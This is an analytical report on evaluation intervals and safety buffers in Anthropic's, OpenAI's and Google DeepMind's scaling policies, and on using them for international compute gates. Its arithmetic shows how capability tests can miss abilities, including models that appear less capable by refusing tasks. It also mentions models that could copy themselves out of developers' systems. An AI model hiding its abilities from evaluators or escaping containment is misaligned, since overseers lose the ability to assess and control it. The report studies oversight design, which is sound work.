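# Evaluation intervals and safety buffers in AI developers' scaling policies, and their use as precedents for international compute gates

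## Scaling policies, compute limits and the problem of testing between steps

An evaluation interval is a limit on how much further an AI developer may train its models before testing them again for dangerous abilities. A safety buffer is the margin between the test result that makes the developer act and the point at which a model would be dangerous. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, three of the leading developers, each published an evaluation interval in 2023 or 2024, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind also published a safety buffer. The companies gave the documents containing these rules different names, but all three can conveniently be called "scaling policies", a term shortened from the title of Anthropic's, which came first.

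Governments may one day need similar rules. Several groups have proposed an international agreement that would cap the computing power used to train any AI model. If the parties ever want to raise the cap, they will have to decide how large a step to allow before everyone stops and tests.

### Training compute and what it predicts

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. A developer trains a language model by feeding it text and repeatedly adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it predicts the text better. A larger model has more weights to adjust, and more text means more rounds of adjustment, so training compute grows roughly with model size multiplied by the amount of text. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*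 gives a rough estimate that a sixfold increase in compute, adjusted for better methods, corresponds to a model about 2 to 2.5 times as large.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the compute for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the compute behind the largest models has doubled about every six months, a 350-million-fold increase over 13 years. At that pace, it quadruples in a year.

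Developers pay for more training compute because it has generally produced models that are better at useful tasks. As compute increases, a model's average error in predicting text falls along a fairly regular curve, known as a scaling law, and lower error has generally brought better performance. But researchers also keep finding better training methods, so a given number of FLOP produces a more capable model each year. The developers therefore wrote their rules in terms of effective compute, which adjusts training compute for better algorithms by counting how much an older method would have needed to reach the same performance.

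A smooth curve for average error also doesn't show when a model will become able to do a particular task, such as planning a cyberattack from start to finish. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities. The disagreement among treaty proposals supports their point. In the comparison in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), the four proposals that give a figure set the threshold for outright prohibition at anywhere from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a thousandfold range.

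Compute is still the most convenient quantity to base a rule on, because a developer can know it before a training run starts. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) acknowledges that regulating capabilities themselves would be more direct, but people often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained or even released it. A developer or regulator can therefore use compute to decide when to test a model, but has to run the tests to find out what it can do.

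### If a model can do X, Y must be in place

The idea of a scaling policy took shape in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities and was then known as ARC Evals. In such a policy, a developer states what level of AI capability it can handle safely with its current protections, and under what conditions it would stop deploying models or building more capable ones until those protections improve. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) expresses the same idea as a conditional rule. If a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer delays release or further development until they are.

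The Carnegie primer works through one case in detail. Capability X is the ability to coach a malicious novice through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon with a "substantial chance of success", which might mean anything above 10 percent. The novice might have a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. Under safeguards Y, the developer may offer the model only if a determined user would reliably fail to get this coaching from it, and may store the weights only if a terrorist group would be very unlikely to obtain them.

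The rule about storage makes tests hard to time, because a thief can steal a model that its developer never meant to release, including one still in training. The developer therefore needs to know about a dangerous capability at about the time it appears, which may be halfway through a run that lasts months. If misuse by customers were the only worry, one careful round of tests before release would be enough.

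Continuous testing would solve the problem, but nobody knows how to do it well. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) lists three obstacles. Developers train models in discrete sizes, evaluating a model in mid-training takes effort, and a meaningful evaluation can be very time-consuming because the testers will probably have to fine-tune the model first (train it a little further on the task). The more a test resembles the real danger, the longer it takes. In the most expensive tests the Carnegie primer describes, researchers recruit novices, give some of them the AI model, and watch whether they can complete laboratory tasks that stand in for the steps of making a weapon. In the cheapest, the model answers biology questions. A developer can run the quiz often but the laboratory trial only occasionally, and the model keeps improving between trials.

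METR hoped that, if evaluations were accurate enough, the if-then form would appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and to people who thought it too early to worry, since a developer would halt only when tests gave it a reason to. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write such policies, and twelve had published one by December 2025, according to METR's survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

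### Interval, buffer and overshoot

An AI developer is like a river town behind a flood wall six metres high. A watchman reads the river gauge from time to time and must call out the sandbag crews if it shows four metres or more. Suppose the river can rise by at most one metre between readings. The watchman reads 3.9 metres and, following his orders, goes home. At the next reading the river is at 4.9 metres. It passed four metres between the readings, but it is still more than a metre below the top of the wall, and the crews can get to work.

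If the river can instead rise by up to three metres between readings, the watchman may again read 3.9 metres, go home, and return to find the water at 6.9 metres and in the streets. The gauge was accurate and he followed his orders, but the town's two-metre margin was too small for a three-metre rise.

The danger threshold is the capability level at which a model would pose unacceptable risk without stronger safeguards. Companies call it a "capability threshold" or "critical capability level". The warning threshold is a test result short of the danger threshold that triggers a pause, stronger safeguards or closer study. The safety buffer is the gap between the two thresholds. The evaluation interval is the maximum gap between tests, which developers state as a growth in effective compute, a length of time, or both. Overshoot occurs when training carries a model past a threshold before any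 test has detected it. A developer can tolerate some overshoot of the warning threshold, but it sets the buffer wider than the capability gain possible in one interval so that it never overshoots the danger threshold.

A developer that claims a 6x safety buffer is forecasting that a model that only just triggers the warning test would need six times as much effective compute to become dangerous. This is a forecast because test scores are not measured in multiples of compute. The steps between evaluations also compound, so two 4x increases in effective compute make a 16x increase. If training continues during testing, the buffer has to cover that growth too. Models can also improve without a new training run, through fine-tuning, better tools or longer reasoning, which is why Anthropic and Google DeepMind added a calendar interval to their compute-based one.

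### From company rule to compute gate

The same problem would come up in an international agreement. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose that a coalition led by the United States and China prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Some existing models were trained with more compute than that ceiling allows. The parties could change the figures later, and the halt is meant to last only until AI development can proceed safely.

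A compute gate is one way to manage such a change, whether the parties are coming out of a full halt or living under a cap. It is a point in an agreement where the permitted training compute may rise only after specified tests have come out well. States would train models up to the current limit, test them for dangerous capabilities, and move to the next limit if they found none that their safeguards could not handle. A warning result would keep the gate shut. (Developers often speak of a model "passing" a warning test when it shows the worrying ability, so in their usage a pass is bad news.)

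The size of each step determines how often testing takes place. Suppose the parties wanted to go from 10^24 FLOP to past 10^26, now a common trigger for extra government scrutiny. This would take seven steps at OpenAI's 2x, four at Anthropic's 4x, and three at Google DeepMind's 6x. These figures are only an illustration, since the companies counted effective compute and the proposed limits are set in raw operations.

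Interest in this kind of controlled scaling has grown. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development (quoted in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *How to pace the US frontier*, 2026). The same month, AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a scenario its forecasters offer as a recommendation rather than a prediction. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the plan has the United States and China move their AI chips into data centres that each side can audit, then raise a ceiling on AI capabilities at the same rate and at the same time. A compute gate would limit compute rather than capabilities, but the two governments would still have to decide how far their ceiling could rise before the next round of tests.

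The company policies are the nearest working precedent for that question. They give numbers for how far apart tests should be, and developers had to apply them to real models under commercial pressure. METR wanted the policies to serve as practice for wider rules, and named treaties as one possible form of international enforcement.

Unlike an international gate, these policies let each company set its own rule, run its own tests and rewrite the rule when it chose. At Anthropic, a change needed the board's approval after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in governing the company. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the chief executive or a designee made decisions by default, and the board could reverse them. Google DeepMind wrote that it expected its framework to "evolve substantially". This freedom leaves outsiders with little to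 rely on, though there was a fair case for it while the science was so young, and METR counted fast revision among the advantages of voluntary policies. *Responsible Scaling* (Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues, 2024) reviewed Anthropic's policy six months after it appeared. It praised the policy as a first step but asked for external checks on individual test results and for standard risk thresholds from a government or industry body.

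States that distrust one another would have to verify how much compute developers use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that authorities in the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have relied on developers' self-reported figures, so existing public rules offer little help. A treaty might handle competition more easily than company policies do. A company that stops at a warning threshold may lose ground to rivals that carry on, so METR advised developers to leave themselves room to continue, openly and as a last resort, if other developers' scaling posed unacceptable risks. A gate that held back all the major developers at once would remove most of that excuse for continuing, provided that the parties could detect cheating.

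The three original rules differed more than one might expect given their common purpose. Google DeepMind announced its framework in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024). It described its evaluation intervals as an aim and planned to have the whole framework in place by early 2025. OpenAI promised to run tests "as often as needed" and listed a doubling of effective compute as one occasion for testing.

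| Developer | Date | Compute interval (effective compute) | Calendar interval | Stated buffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19 September 2023 | Every 4x | Every 3 months | 6x |
| OpenAI | 18 December 2023 | Any increase above 2x | None fixed for tests; monthly reports | No figure |
| Google DeepMind | 17 May 2024 | Every 6x (aim) | Every 3 months of fine-tuning progress (aim) | 6x, or 3 months of fine-tuning |

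None of the three survives in its first form, as the later wordings in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* make plain.

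## Anthropic's 2023 rule: tests every 4x, with warnings set 6x early

Anthropic described the test interval and safety buffer in its 2023 policy in enough detail for readers to check the arithmetic. Version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, an AI governance research centre. The same arithmetic still applies to any rule that spaces tests by growth in compute, as a compute gate would.

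### What Anthropic promised to test, and when

In version 1.0, Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modeled on the US government's biosafety levels for work with dangerous pathogens. It placed its 2023 models at ASL-2, meaning they showed early signs of dangerous abilities but did not yet pose a risk of catastrophe. A model would reach ASL-3, the next level, if access to it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. A model would also reach ASL-3 if extra work costing less than 1 percent of its training budget could make it meet either condition, because a thief who stole the weights could do that work too.

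Anthropic promised to test for ASL-3 abilities after every 4x increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. It would also test every three months.

The clause about mid-training matters because the gap between one model size and the next can exceed 4x, in which case a developer that waited for the finished model would miss the point at which the rule called for a test. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's model Mythos costs about five times as much as earlier ones, and infers that it may be about five times as large. If the training text grew too, compute increased by even more.

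Unfinished models are hard to test, however. They have not been through the later stages of fine-tuning, so they may score below their underlying ability, and Anthropic warned that performance might not rise in proportion to compute during a run. It promised to fine-tune partly trained models before testing them, and thought that at higher safety levels it might have to put them through the full process each time. To save effort, it also allowed staff to start with a multiple-choice test and run a thorough evaluation only if the model did well. The first test therefore has to be reliable, because a model it wrongly clears will not get the thorough evaluation.

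Because of these obstacles, Anthropic did not expect to stop training exactly at the edge of ASL-3. It made its 6x buffer larger than the 4x interval so that training could continue during the tests.

The policy's appendix gives one worked example of such a warning, for the ability to act autonomously. Anthropic listed five placeholder tasks, each meant to take a human expert roughly two to eight hours. In one, the model would have to fine-tune an open-source language model to insult anyone who asked for its birthday but otherwise behave normally. The model would get ten tries at each task, with a budget of roughly $1,000 per try, and would pass the task if it succeeded once. The warning would be triggered if the model passed at least half the tasks, meaning three of the five.

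Anthropic wrote that it chose this "conservative 50% threshold" to implement the safety buffer. It gave no calculation connecting three tasks out of five with a sixfold gap in compute, and conceded in 2024 that the science was too immature to specify such a buffer with confidence. The main text of version 1.0 uses the same 50 percent success rate to define an ASL-3 model, which is hard to reconcile with the appendix. On that reading, the warning and danger thresholds were the same score, so there was no buffer.

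### What a warning would set off

After a warning, if Anthropic already had the ASL-3 containment measures in place (chiefly, security good enough that criminals and terrorists would be unlikely to steal the weights), staff would make sure these were active and continue training. Otherwise, they would pause training and assess how much risk the model posed. Anthropic planned for four possible findings from this assessment, numbered 2a to 2d.

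In case 2a, the analysis shows that the test was too cautious because the real buffer was wider than 6x, and the model is neither dangerous nor close to being dangerous. Staff then write new tests, and training resumes once the board has approved a revised policy. A protocol needs a way to resume training in such cases, or one badly chosen test could permanently halt work on a harmless model. This is also the easiest branch to abuse, because the company that wants to resume training decides whether the test was too cautious. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust could object, but version 1.0 gave no outside body a role in that decision.

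In case 2b, the model really is close to ASL-3, and training stays paused until Anthropic has defined the next safety level and put its containment measures in place. Anthropic designed the scheme so that training would pause at this point, when the model has only just triggered the warning and is still slightly below the level of real concern.

Case 2c applies when a model passes the danger threshold during training and nobody notices in time. Staff would immediately lock down access to the weights, and the chief executive, the head of information security and others would meet to decide whether to delete the weights. Pausing training would not be enough, because someone could still steal the model. Anthropic would then investigate what went wrong and change the policy, for instance by testing more often.

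In case 2d, customers are already using a model when Anthropic learns that its testers never drew out the model's full ability and that it can trip the warning. Anthropic would stop offering the model to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. It expected that, because of the buffer, it would usually not have to withdraw the model altogether. Anthropic was therefore counting on one buffer to cover both the growth between tests and any ability that the tests had missed.

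### The interval-and-buffer inequality

Let D be the effective compute at which a model becomes dangerous, B the buffer and I the interval. The warning then sits at D/B. The worst case is a model that falls just short of the warning, because the developer goes on training it for a full interval. At the next test it has reached I × D/B. If training continues during that test and effective compute grows by a further factor G before the results arrive, the model ends up at G × I × D/B. It stays below D only if

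G × I < B.

If a model becomes dangerous at 600 units of effective compute, a 6x buffer sets the warning at 100. A model tested at 99 does not trigger the warning, so the developer continues training and tests again at 396. The model is then past the warning, but its effective compute can still grow by a factor of about 1.5 (the buffer of 6 divided by the interval of 4) before it becomes dangerous.

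That 1.5x is all the slack in Anthropic's rule. If a developer pauses training during each round of tests, G is 1 and the full 1.5x is left for other problems. A developer that keeps training has to get the results and act on them before effective compute grows by half.

### From multiples to months

Converting multiples of effective compute into months requires an assumed growth rate. The illustrative rates used here come from a footnote in version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy (July 2026). The footnote describes a year in which training compute grows 3x and algorithms become 3x more efficient, so effective compute grows 9x. If progress ran twice as fast, one year would bring two years' worth of growth, or 81x. If effective compute grows steadily by a factor of g each year, it takes ln m / ln g years to grow by a factor of m.

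| | At 9x a year | At 81x a year |
|---|---|---|
| Time to grow 4x (the interval) | 7.6 months | 3.8 months |
| Time to grow 1.5x (the slack) | 67 days | 34 days |
| Time to grow 6x (the whole buffer) | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |
| Growth in three months | 1.7x | 3x |
| Growth in six months | 3x | 9x |

At either rate, the original three-month interval would have ended before effective compute grew 4x. But Anthropic lengthened the interval to six months in 2024, and at the faster rate effective compute would grow 9x in that time, exceeding the 6x buffer. The 4x trigger would still require a test after 3.8 months if the company's measure of effective compute captured the growth. Otherwise, the six-month test would come after the buffer had been used up.

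*Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critique of the 2024 revision, anticipated this. It accepted a six-month interval for the time being, but argued that once models were closer to danger and progress was faster, a test within the past six months that found the model outside the buffer would offer little reassurance. The alternative, testing each final model before release, delays the release, which gives the developer a reason to rush the tests.

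An 81x increase in one year no longer looks far-fetched. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that capabilities at the company had improved about twice as fast over the previous twelve months as in the twelve months before that. METR based the published comparison on Anthropic's internal version of a public capability index. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

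Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reports that Anthropic told investors it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, which requires a doubling of the rate of progress. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. This evidence doesn't directly measure effective compute, and the 9x starting point is only an example, but the evidence suggests that a treaty drafter should look at the right-hand column as well as the left.

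A count of arithmetic operations might not reveal the difference either. If raw compute keeps growing 3x a year while effective compute grows 81x, better algorithms must supply the other 27x. An inspector who counted only FLOP would see the same 3x in both years.

Annual rates can also make the slack look longer than it is, because a single training run gains effective compute much faster than the industry average. The pseudonymous commentator gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, cites outside estimates that the largest runs last three to four months. Suppose a run lasts 100 days at a steady pace and ends at 10x the effective compute of the last model tested. It reaches 4x on day 40 and 6x on day 60. If the last model had fallen just short of the warning, the developer would have 20 days to fine-tune the half-trained model, test it, interpret the results and stop the run, rather than the 67 the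 table suggests. For a run like that, pausing during the tests looks much safer than relying on the slack.

### What has to be true for the rule to work

The inequality protects people only if four demanding conditions hold. The developer has to know at what level of ability a model becomes dangerous, and ability has to grow smoothly with effective compute. Testers have to find everything a model can do, and the measure of effective compute has to include every source of improvement.

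Nobody can observe the danger threshold, D, in advance, so the size of the buffer is a forecast and may be wrong. If Anthropic believed that its warning sat 6x below D but the true figure was 3x, a model that fell just short of the warning would be at about one-third of D. The next test would come at four times that level, or about 1.33 D, so the model would be a third past D even if everyone had followed the rule exactly.

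In this case, a model could overshoot but would not always do so, because the last clear test will rarely fall right below the warning. If that test is equally likely to fall anywhere in the 4x range below the warning, on a log scale, the model will be past the danger level at the next test about one time in five. If effective compute also grows 1.5x before the results come in, the chance rises to one in two.

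Setting the warning too early does less harm than setting it too late. If the true buffer were 12x, the developer would stop at half the effective compute at which it needed to, which means pausing about four months early if effective compute grows 9x a year. Analysis during the pause could also reveal the false alarm (case 2a). If the warning is set too late, the developer may learn of the mistake only in case 2c, after the dangerous model exists.

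The policy assumed from the start that capabilities would grow smoothly. One commenter on *RSPs are pauses done right*, a defence of such policies, summarised the approach as "run evals, have safety buffer, assume continuity". If an ability goes from absent to dangerous within a single 4x step, there is no intermediate score to trigger a warning, and a wider buffer written into the policy won't help. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one limitation of its analysis of misaligned models that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale".

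Recent data from OpenAI concern a slightly different kind of smoothness, the pace of progress over time. In 2023 Anthropic gave loss, a model's average error in predicting text, as an example of a measure it might use to track effective compute. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted a line to the loss of OpenAI's models. On OpenAI's scale, loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

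gw thinks the sudden change has a mundane explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years, and then two years of ordinary human research paid off at once. That would be less alarming than AI speeding up its own development. It makes little difference to someone who has to schedule tests, though. A developer that had fixed its test dates using the trend from 2022 to 2025 would have been caught out on either account. A developer that tested whenever the measured error had fallen far enough would have coped better, as long as it could run the tests more often at short notice.

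Testing is the weakest of these conditions because, as Anthropic acknowledged in version 1.0, nobody can currently put an upper bound on what a language model can do. For example, a model may refuse a test task because its developer trained it to be harmless, and so appear less capable than it is. Anthropic therefore chose to test versions trained to be as helpful as possible, using the best elicitation methods it knew.

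Any ability that testers miss uses up slack. If they underestimate a model by a factor E, measured in effective compute, the warning fires E times too late, and the condition becomes

E × G × I < B.

The errors multiply, so small ones can together break the rule. If the testers underestimate the model by 1.3x and it grows 1.2x during the tests, the product is 1.56x, which exceeds Anthropic's 1.5x margin.

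In a comment under *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a member of the company's alignment stress-testing team acknowledged "significant under-elicitation" in its testing. The commenter added that the models were so far from the thresholds that even better elicitation would have been unlikely to take them across. That is reassuring about those models, but it is weak evidence for the buffer, which has to work when a model is close to a threshold.

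Even good tests do not all fire at one exact level of ability. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, built a mathematical model of this. They rank tests by how severe a danger each one can detect, and take the most severe danger found as the estimate of what the AI system can do. The estimate can only be a lower bound. The chance of noticing that a system has crossed a threshold is

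1 − exp(−S),

where S is the sensitivity of the tests added up over the whole range between the threshold and the system's true level. Just past the threshold, S is close to zero and the tests will probably miss the crossing. The chance of detection improves as the system moves further beyond it, unless there is a gap in the tests, in which case it stops improving until the system has crossed the gap.

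Anthropic's numbers leave little room for such a lag. If the tests miss a model at 1.5 times the warning level, it will be at 6 times that level, the danger threshold, after another 4x. So even with training paused during each round, the tests have to catch practically every model above 1.5 times the warning level. Suppose a set of tests catches half of the models at that point and is equally sensitive, per multiple of effective compute, everywhere above the warning level. By the formula, it would still miss about 9 percent of models at 4 times the warning level. Each of those would reach 16 times the warning level, or 2.7 times the danger threshold, before the next test.

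Bova and colleagues recommend dividing testing effort between tests near the current frontier and tests for more severe dangers. The first kind keeps the estimate up to date, and the second limits how far a system's dangerous capabilities can advance before a test detects them.

The measure of effective compute does not register some improvements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's loss figures barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later stages of training and from models that reason at length before answering. Kaplan (2026), writing for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains more generally that the loss of a newly pretrained model does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, in which developers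 teach it to solve science problems and write code.

If OpenAI had followed Anthropic's 2023 rule and measured effective compute only by this loss, the 4x trigger might never have fired between those two models. In that case, the requirement to test every three months would have prompted all of the testing, about eleven rounds.

Anthropic wrote in version 1.0 that it might need to tighten the rule at higher safety levels, by testing every 2x or by widening the buffer to allow for faster progress in post-training and elicitation. Testing every 2x with the same 6x buffer would double the slack to 3x, which lasts six months at growth of 9x a year and three months at 81x. If the warning were set too late and the true buffer were only 3x, the developer would still have 1.5x of slack, as much as the original rule gave with a full 6x buffer.

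This would require twice as many tests, one every 3.8 months at growth of 9x a year and one every 58 days at 81x a year. Anthropic later said that even a three-month schedule had led its teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing.

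## The OpenAI and Google DeepMind versions, and the reasons given for the numbers

Anthropic thought that at higher safety levels it might need to test models after every 2x increase in compute. OpenAI adopted that interval for all its leading models in December 2023, but without a numerical buffer. Five months later, Google DeepMind published a 6x interval and a 6x buffer.

### OpenAI: a test at every doubling, and forecasts instead of a buffer

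OpenAI promised tests before, during and after training. It would run new tests after an increase of more than 2x in effective compute or after a major algorithmic breakthrough. The second trigger meant the company could test after a discovery without first working out how much effective compute the discovery was equivalent to.

Testers would rate each model's risk, both without and with safeguards, as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cyberattacks, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. For the ratings without safeguards, OpenAI planned to fine-tune a version of the model for the misuse in question, to see the worst case it knew of. The company could release a model only if every rating with safeguards was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if all of those ratings were high or lower.

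Repeating all this at every doubling is a lot of work. In an early review, *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, Zvi Mowshowitz preferred 2x to Anthropic's 4x but pointed out that drawing out a model's full potential each time would be neither fast nor cheap. The rounds can also come close together. The training run imagined earlier, which lasts 100 days and ends at 10x the effective compute of the last model tested, reaches 2x on day 20, 4x on day 40 and 8x on day 80. A team that needed three weeks to fine-tune and test the 2x version would still be working on it when the 4x version was due for testing.

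OpenAI relied on forecasts rather than a buffer like Anthropic's, so its obligations applied if a model reached a risk level or was "forecasted to reach" it. If OpenAI forecast high risk, it had to make its security strong enough to prevent theft by the time the model reached that level. If it forecast critical risk, it had to have safeguards ready that would bring the rating back down to high. OpenAI explained that many safeguards, such as better security, take time to put in place. A dedicated team would make the forecasts, drawing on research into how dangerous capabilities grow with scale, and report monthly to the company's leaders and board.

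A forecast can serve as a buffer, and might work better than a fixed one, which is a single guess about the distance to danger. A team can revise its forecast after each round of tests and make a separate one for each kind of risk. But the team has to forecast far enough ahead, and OpenAI did not specify how far, or how sure the forecasters had to be. Without a time limit, the trigger could always be on, because a company that keeps building more powerful models can expect to reach high risk eventually.

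The team's forecasts need to look far enough ahead to leave time to install stronger security. Suppose that takes six months, during which training continues and effective compute grows at 9x a year. Effective compute would grow 3x in those six months. It may also have grown 2x since the previous round, when the forecast fell just short of the trigger. The team would therefore have to look 6x ahead, the same as Anthropic's buffer. At 81x a year, it would have to look 18x ahead. Pausing training would shorten the distance, but OpenAI described a pause as a potentially necessary last resort.

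The risk levels offered a cruder warning, since a model should normally reach high before it reaches critical. In cybersecurity, a model could count as high risk by carrying out an attack from start to finish when given a detailed strategy. It would be critical if it could devise and carry out new attacks on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. Mowshowitz thought the two levels often looked remarkably close. If high and critical are less than 2x apart in effective compute, a model can be medium at one test and critical at the next.

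He therefore wanted OpenAI to stop earlier, whenever further training might plausibly take a model to critical before the next checkpoint. The Federation of American Scientists made a similar argument about autonomy in *Scaling AI Safely*. Under OpenAI's definition, a model had critical autonomy if, among other things, it could copy itself out of the company's computers despite their security. Other safeguards would be little use against such a model, so the Federation thought a stronger policy would forbid training or keeping any model that came close to this level. Both reviewers were in effect asking for a buffer, but neither specified how large it should be.

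A model would also have critical autonomy if it could do AI research entirely by itself. OpenAI's example was finding and confirming a way to make training twice as efficient, and one such discovery could use up a whole test interval.

### Google DeepMind: an interval as wide as the buffer

Google DeepMind planned "early warning evaluations" that would flag a model if it might reach a danger threshold before the next round of tests. According to a footnote, the company would choose tests that it was confident a model would pass before it came within 6x in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, of the threshold. It also aimed to test after every 6x increase in effective compute, so its minimum buffer equaled one testing interval.

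That leaves no margin for growth during testing. In the earlier example, with danger at 600 units of effective compute and the warning at 100, a model tested at 99 reaches 594 by Google DeepMind's next test, 1 percent below danger, compared with 396 by Anthropic's. If training continues during that test and effective compute grows another 1.5x, the model reaches 891 under Google DeepMind's policy, past the danger threshold, and 594 under Anthropic's.

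This is the worst case. If the last clear test is equally likely to fall anywhere in the 6x range below the warning, on a log scale, the extra 1.5x takes the model past the danger threshold a little less than one time in four. A developer could prevent this by pausing during each round of tests, but would still have no allowance for an ability the testers missed or a warning they set too late.

There may have been more room than this, because Google DeepMind wanted to be confident of *at least* 6x. A developer whose estimates could be wrong by a factor of two would have to aim for 12x to be sure of getting 6x, and would have 2x of slack if its estimate was right. But the company didn't say how confident it wanted to be, so outsiders can't tell how much room there was.

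The three-month trigger could also have helped, because effective compute that grows 9x a year grows only 1.7x in three months. Growth between strictly quarterly tests would have used up much less of the buffer. But Google DeepMind counted months of "fine-tuning progress", which need not match calendar months during a large training run. Even a limit of three calendar months would have come too late for the 100-day run, which reaches 6x on day 60.

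The "or" in the footnote causes another problem, because a model can gain from more compute and better fine-tuning at once. Suppose, for illustration, that three months of progress in fine-tuning is worth a doubling of effective compute. A model 7x below the danger threshold is outside both limits, since fine-tuning alone would take more than eight months to close the gap. The tests might then give no warning, and before the next round of tests the developer could train a successor with 6x the effective compute and three months of better fine-tuning. Together these are worth 12x, which puts the new model 1.7x past the threshold. The buffer would have to be wider than 12x to cover both.

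Under a looser reading of the footnote, a test that triggers three months' worth of fine-tuning before the danger threshold might satisfy the condition by itself. With the same made-up figures, that buffer is only 2x, so a 6x interval between tests could carry a model to three times the danger threshold.

After a warning, Google DeepMind would write a response plan. If its safeguards were not ready, it could pause development or deployment, or take other steps such as designing more precise warning tests. With so little slack, the model that set off the warning may already be almost at the danger threshold, so designing new tests looks safe only if training stops in the meantime.

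A developer that overshot one of Google DeepMind's danger thresholds would also have less time to run every later test. That threshold covered models that could significantly accelerate AI research, for example by making algorithmic progress three times as fast. At the growth rates used earlier, algorithms would then improve 27x a year instead of 3x, and effective compute would grow 81x a year instead of 9x.

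### Where 2x, 4x and 6x came from

None of the three policies explains why its interval is 2x, 4x or 6x, and there seems to be no public derivation. Anthropic cited the cost of tests and the discrete sizes of models, which are good reasons not to test continuously but would support 3x or 5x equally well. An Anthropic researcher who helped draft the company's policy wrote *RSPs are pauses done right*, but mostly declined to discuss that policy in the comments because he wanted to focus on scaling policies in general.

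Google DeepMind estimates that 6x corresponds to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large, which gives engineers a rough sense of the size of these steps. If a developer increases model size and training text by the same factor, the model grows by the square root of the increase in compute. The square root of 6 is about 2.4, near the top of Google DeepMind's range. By the same rule, Anthropic's 4x corresponds to doubling both the model and the text, and OpenAI's 2x to a model about 1.4 times as large. Doubling a model might be a convenient step for a developer planning its next one, but the increase in size doesn't measure how much more dangerous the model would be.

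METR's general definition of a scaling policy allows any spacing of tests, but METR also influenced the companies more directly. According to the Federation of American Scientists, METR helped Anthropic write its policy, and Google DeepMind thanked METR for its expertise. This might be why both companies chose a 6x buffer, but that is a guess.

The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) addressed overshoot by suggesting "intentionally lower buffer thresholds to trigger actions", so that developers would have safeguards in place before a model reached the most worrying level. It also suggested testing at preset checkpoints during training, but gave no multiple for either. The guidance appeared five weeks after Anthropic's policy and was meant to collect practices that companies were already using or researchers were considering, so it is weak evidence that anyone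 had arrived at Anthropic's design independently.

The UK government described the kind of evidence that could justify a multiple. Before training a large model, a developer would test earlier or similar models to see how much dangerous capabilities grow with size. During training, it would check whether its predictions were accurate. It could then choose an interval short enough that test scores should rise only slightly between rounds. OpenAI promised research on these trends, but none of the three policies based its interval on such data.

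Without that evidence, choosing an interval is mostly a matter of weighing the number of test rounds against the width of the buffer. A longer interval requires fewer rounds but a wider buffer, so the developer has to stop or add safeguards earlier, while its models are weaker. The table shows the trade-off if the slack stays at Anthropic's 1.5x.

| Interval | Rounds of tests as effective compute grows 100x | Buffer needed for 1.5x slack | Time from warning level to danger, at 9x a year |
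|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 7 | 3x | 6 months |
| 4x | 4 | 6x | 9.8 months |
| 6x | 3 | 9x | 12 months |

Google DeepMind combined the interval in the bottom row with the buffer in the middle one.

In their March 2024 review, Anderson-Samways and colleagues called Anthropic's monitoring during training "decently strong" and did not discuss whether 4x was the right interval. They were more concerned with how much risk each safety level allowed. For accidents that kill at least 1,000 people, they found that regulators in other industries had set maximum risks ranging from one in 10,000 to one in 10 billion a year. They tentatively suggested choosing a figure in that range for ASL-4 and setting the ASL-3 threshold at one-hundredth of that risk.

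This margin has a basis in how societies treat other dangers, and no one has shown a comparable basis for 6x. But a developer can't use the margin to schedule tests without knowing how much effective compute separates the two levels of risk.

The three companies' intervals also can't be treated as independent estimates that roughly agree, because Google DeepMind cited both earlier policies in its framework and had their numbers available when it chose its own.

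### Few later policies adopted a multiple

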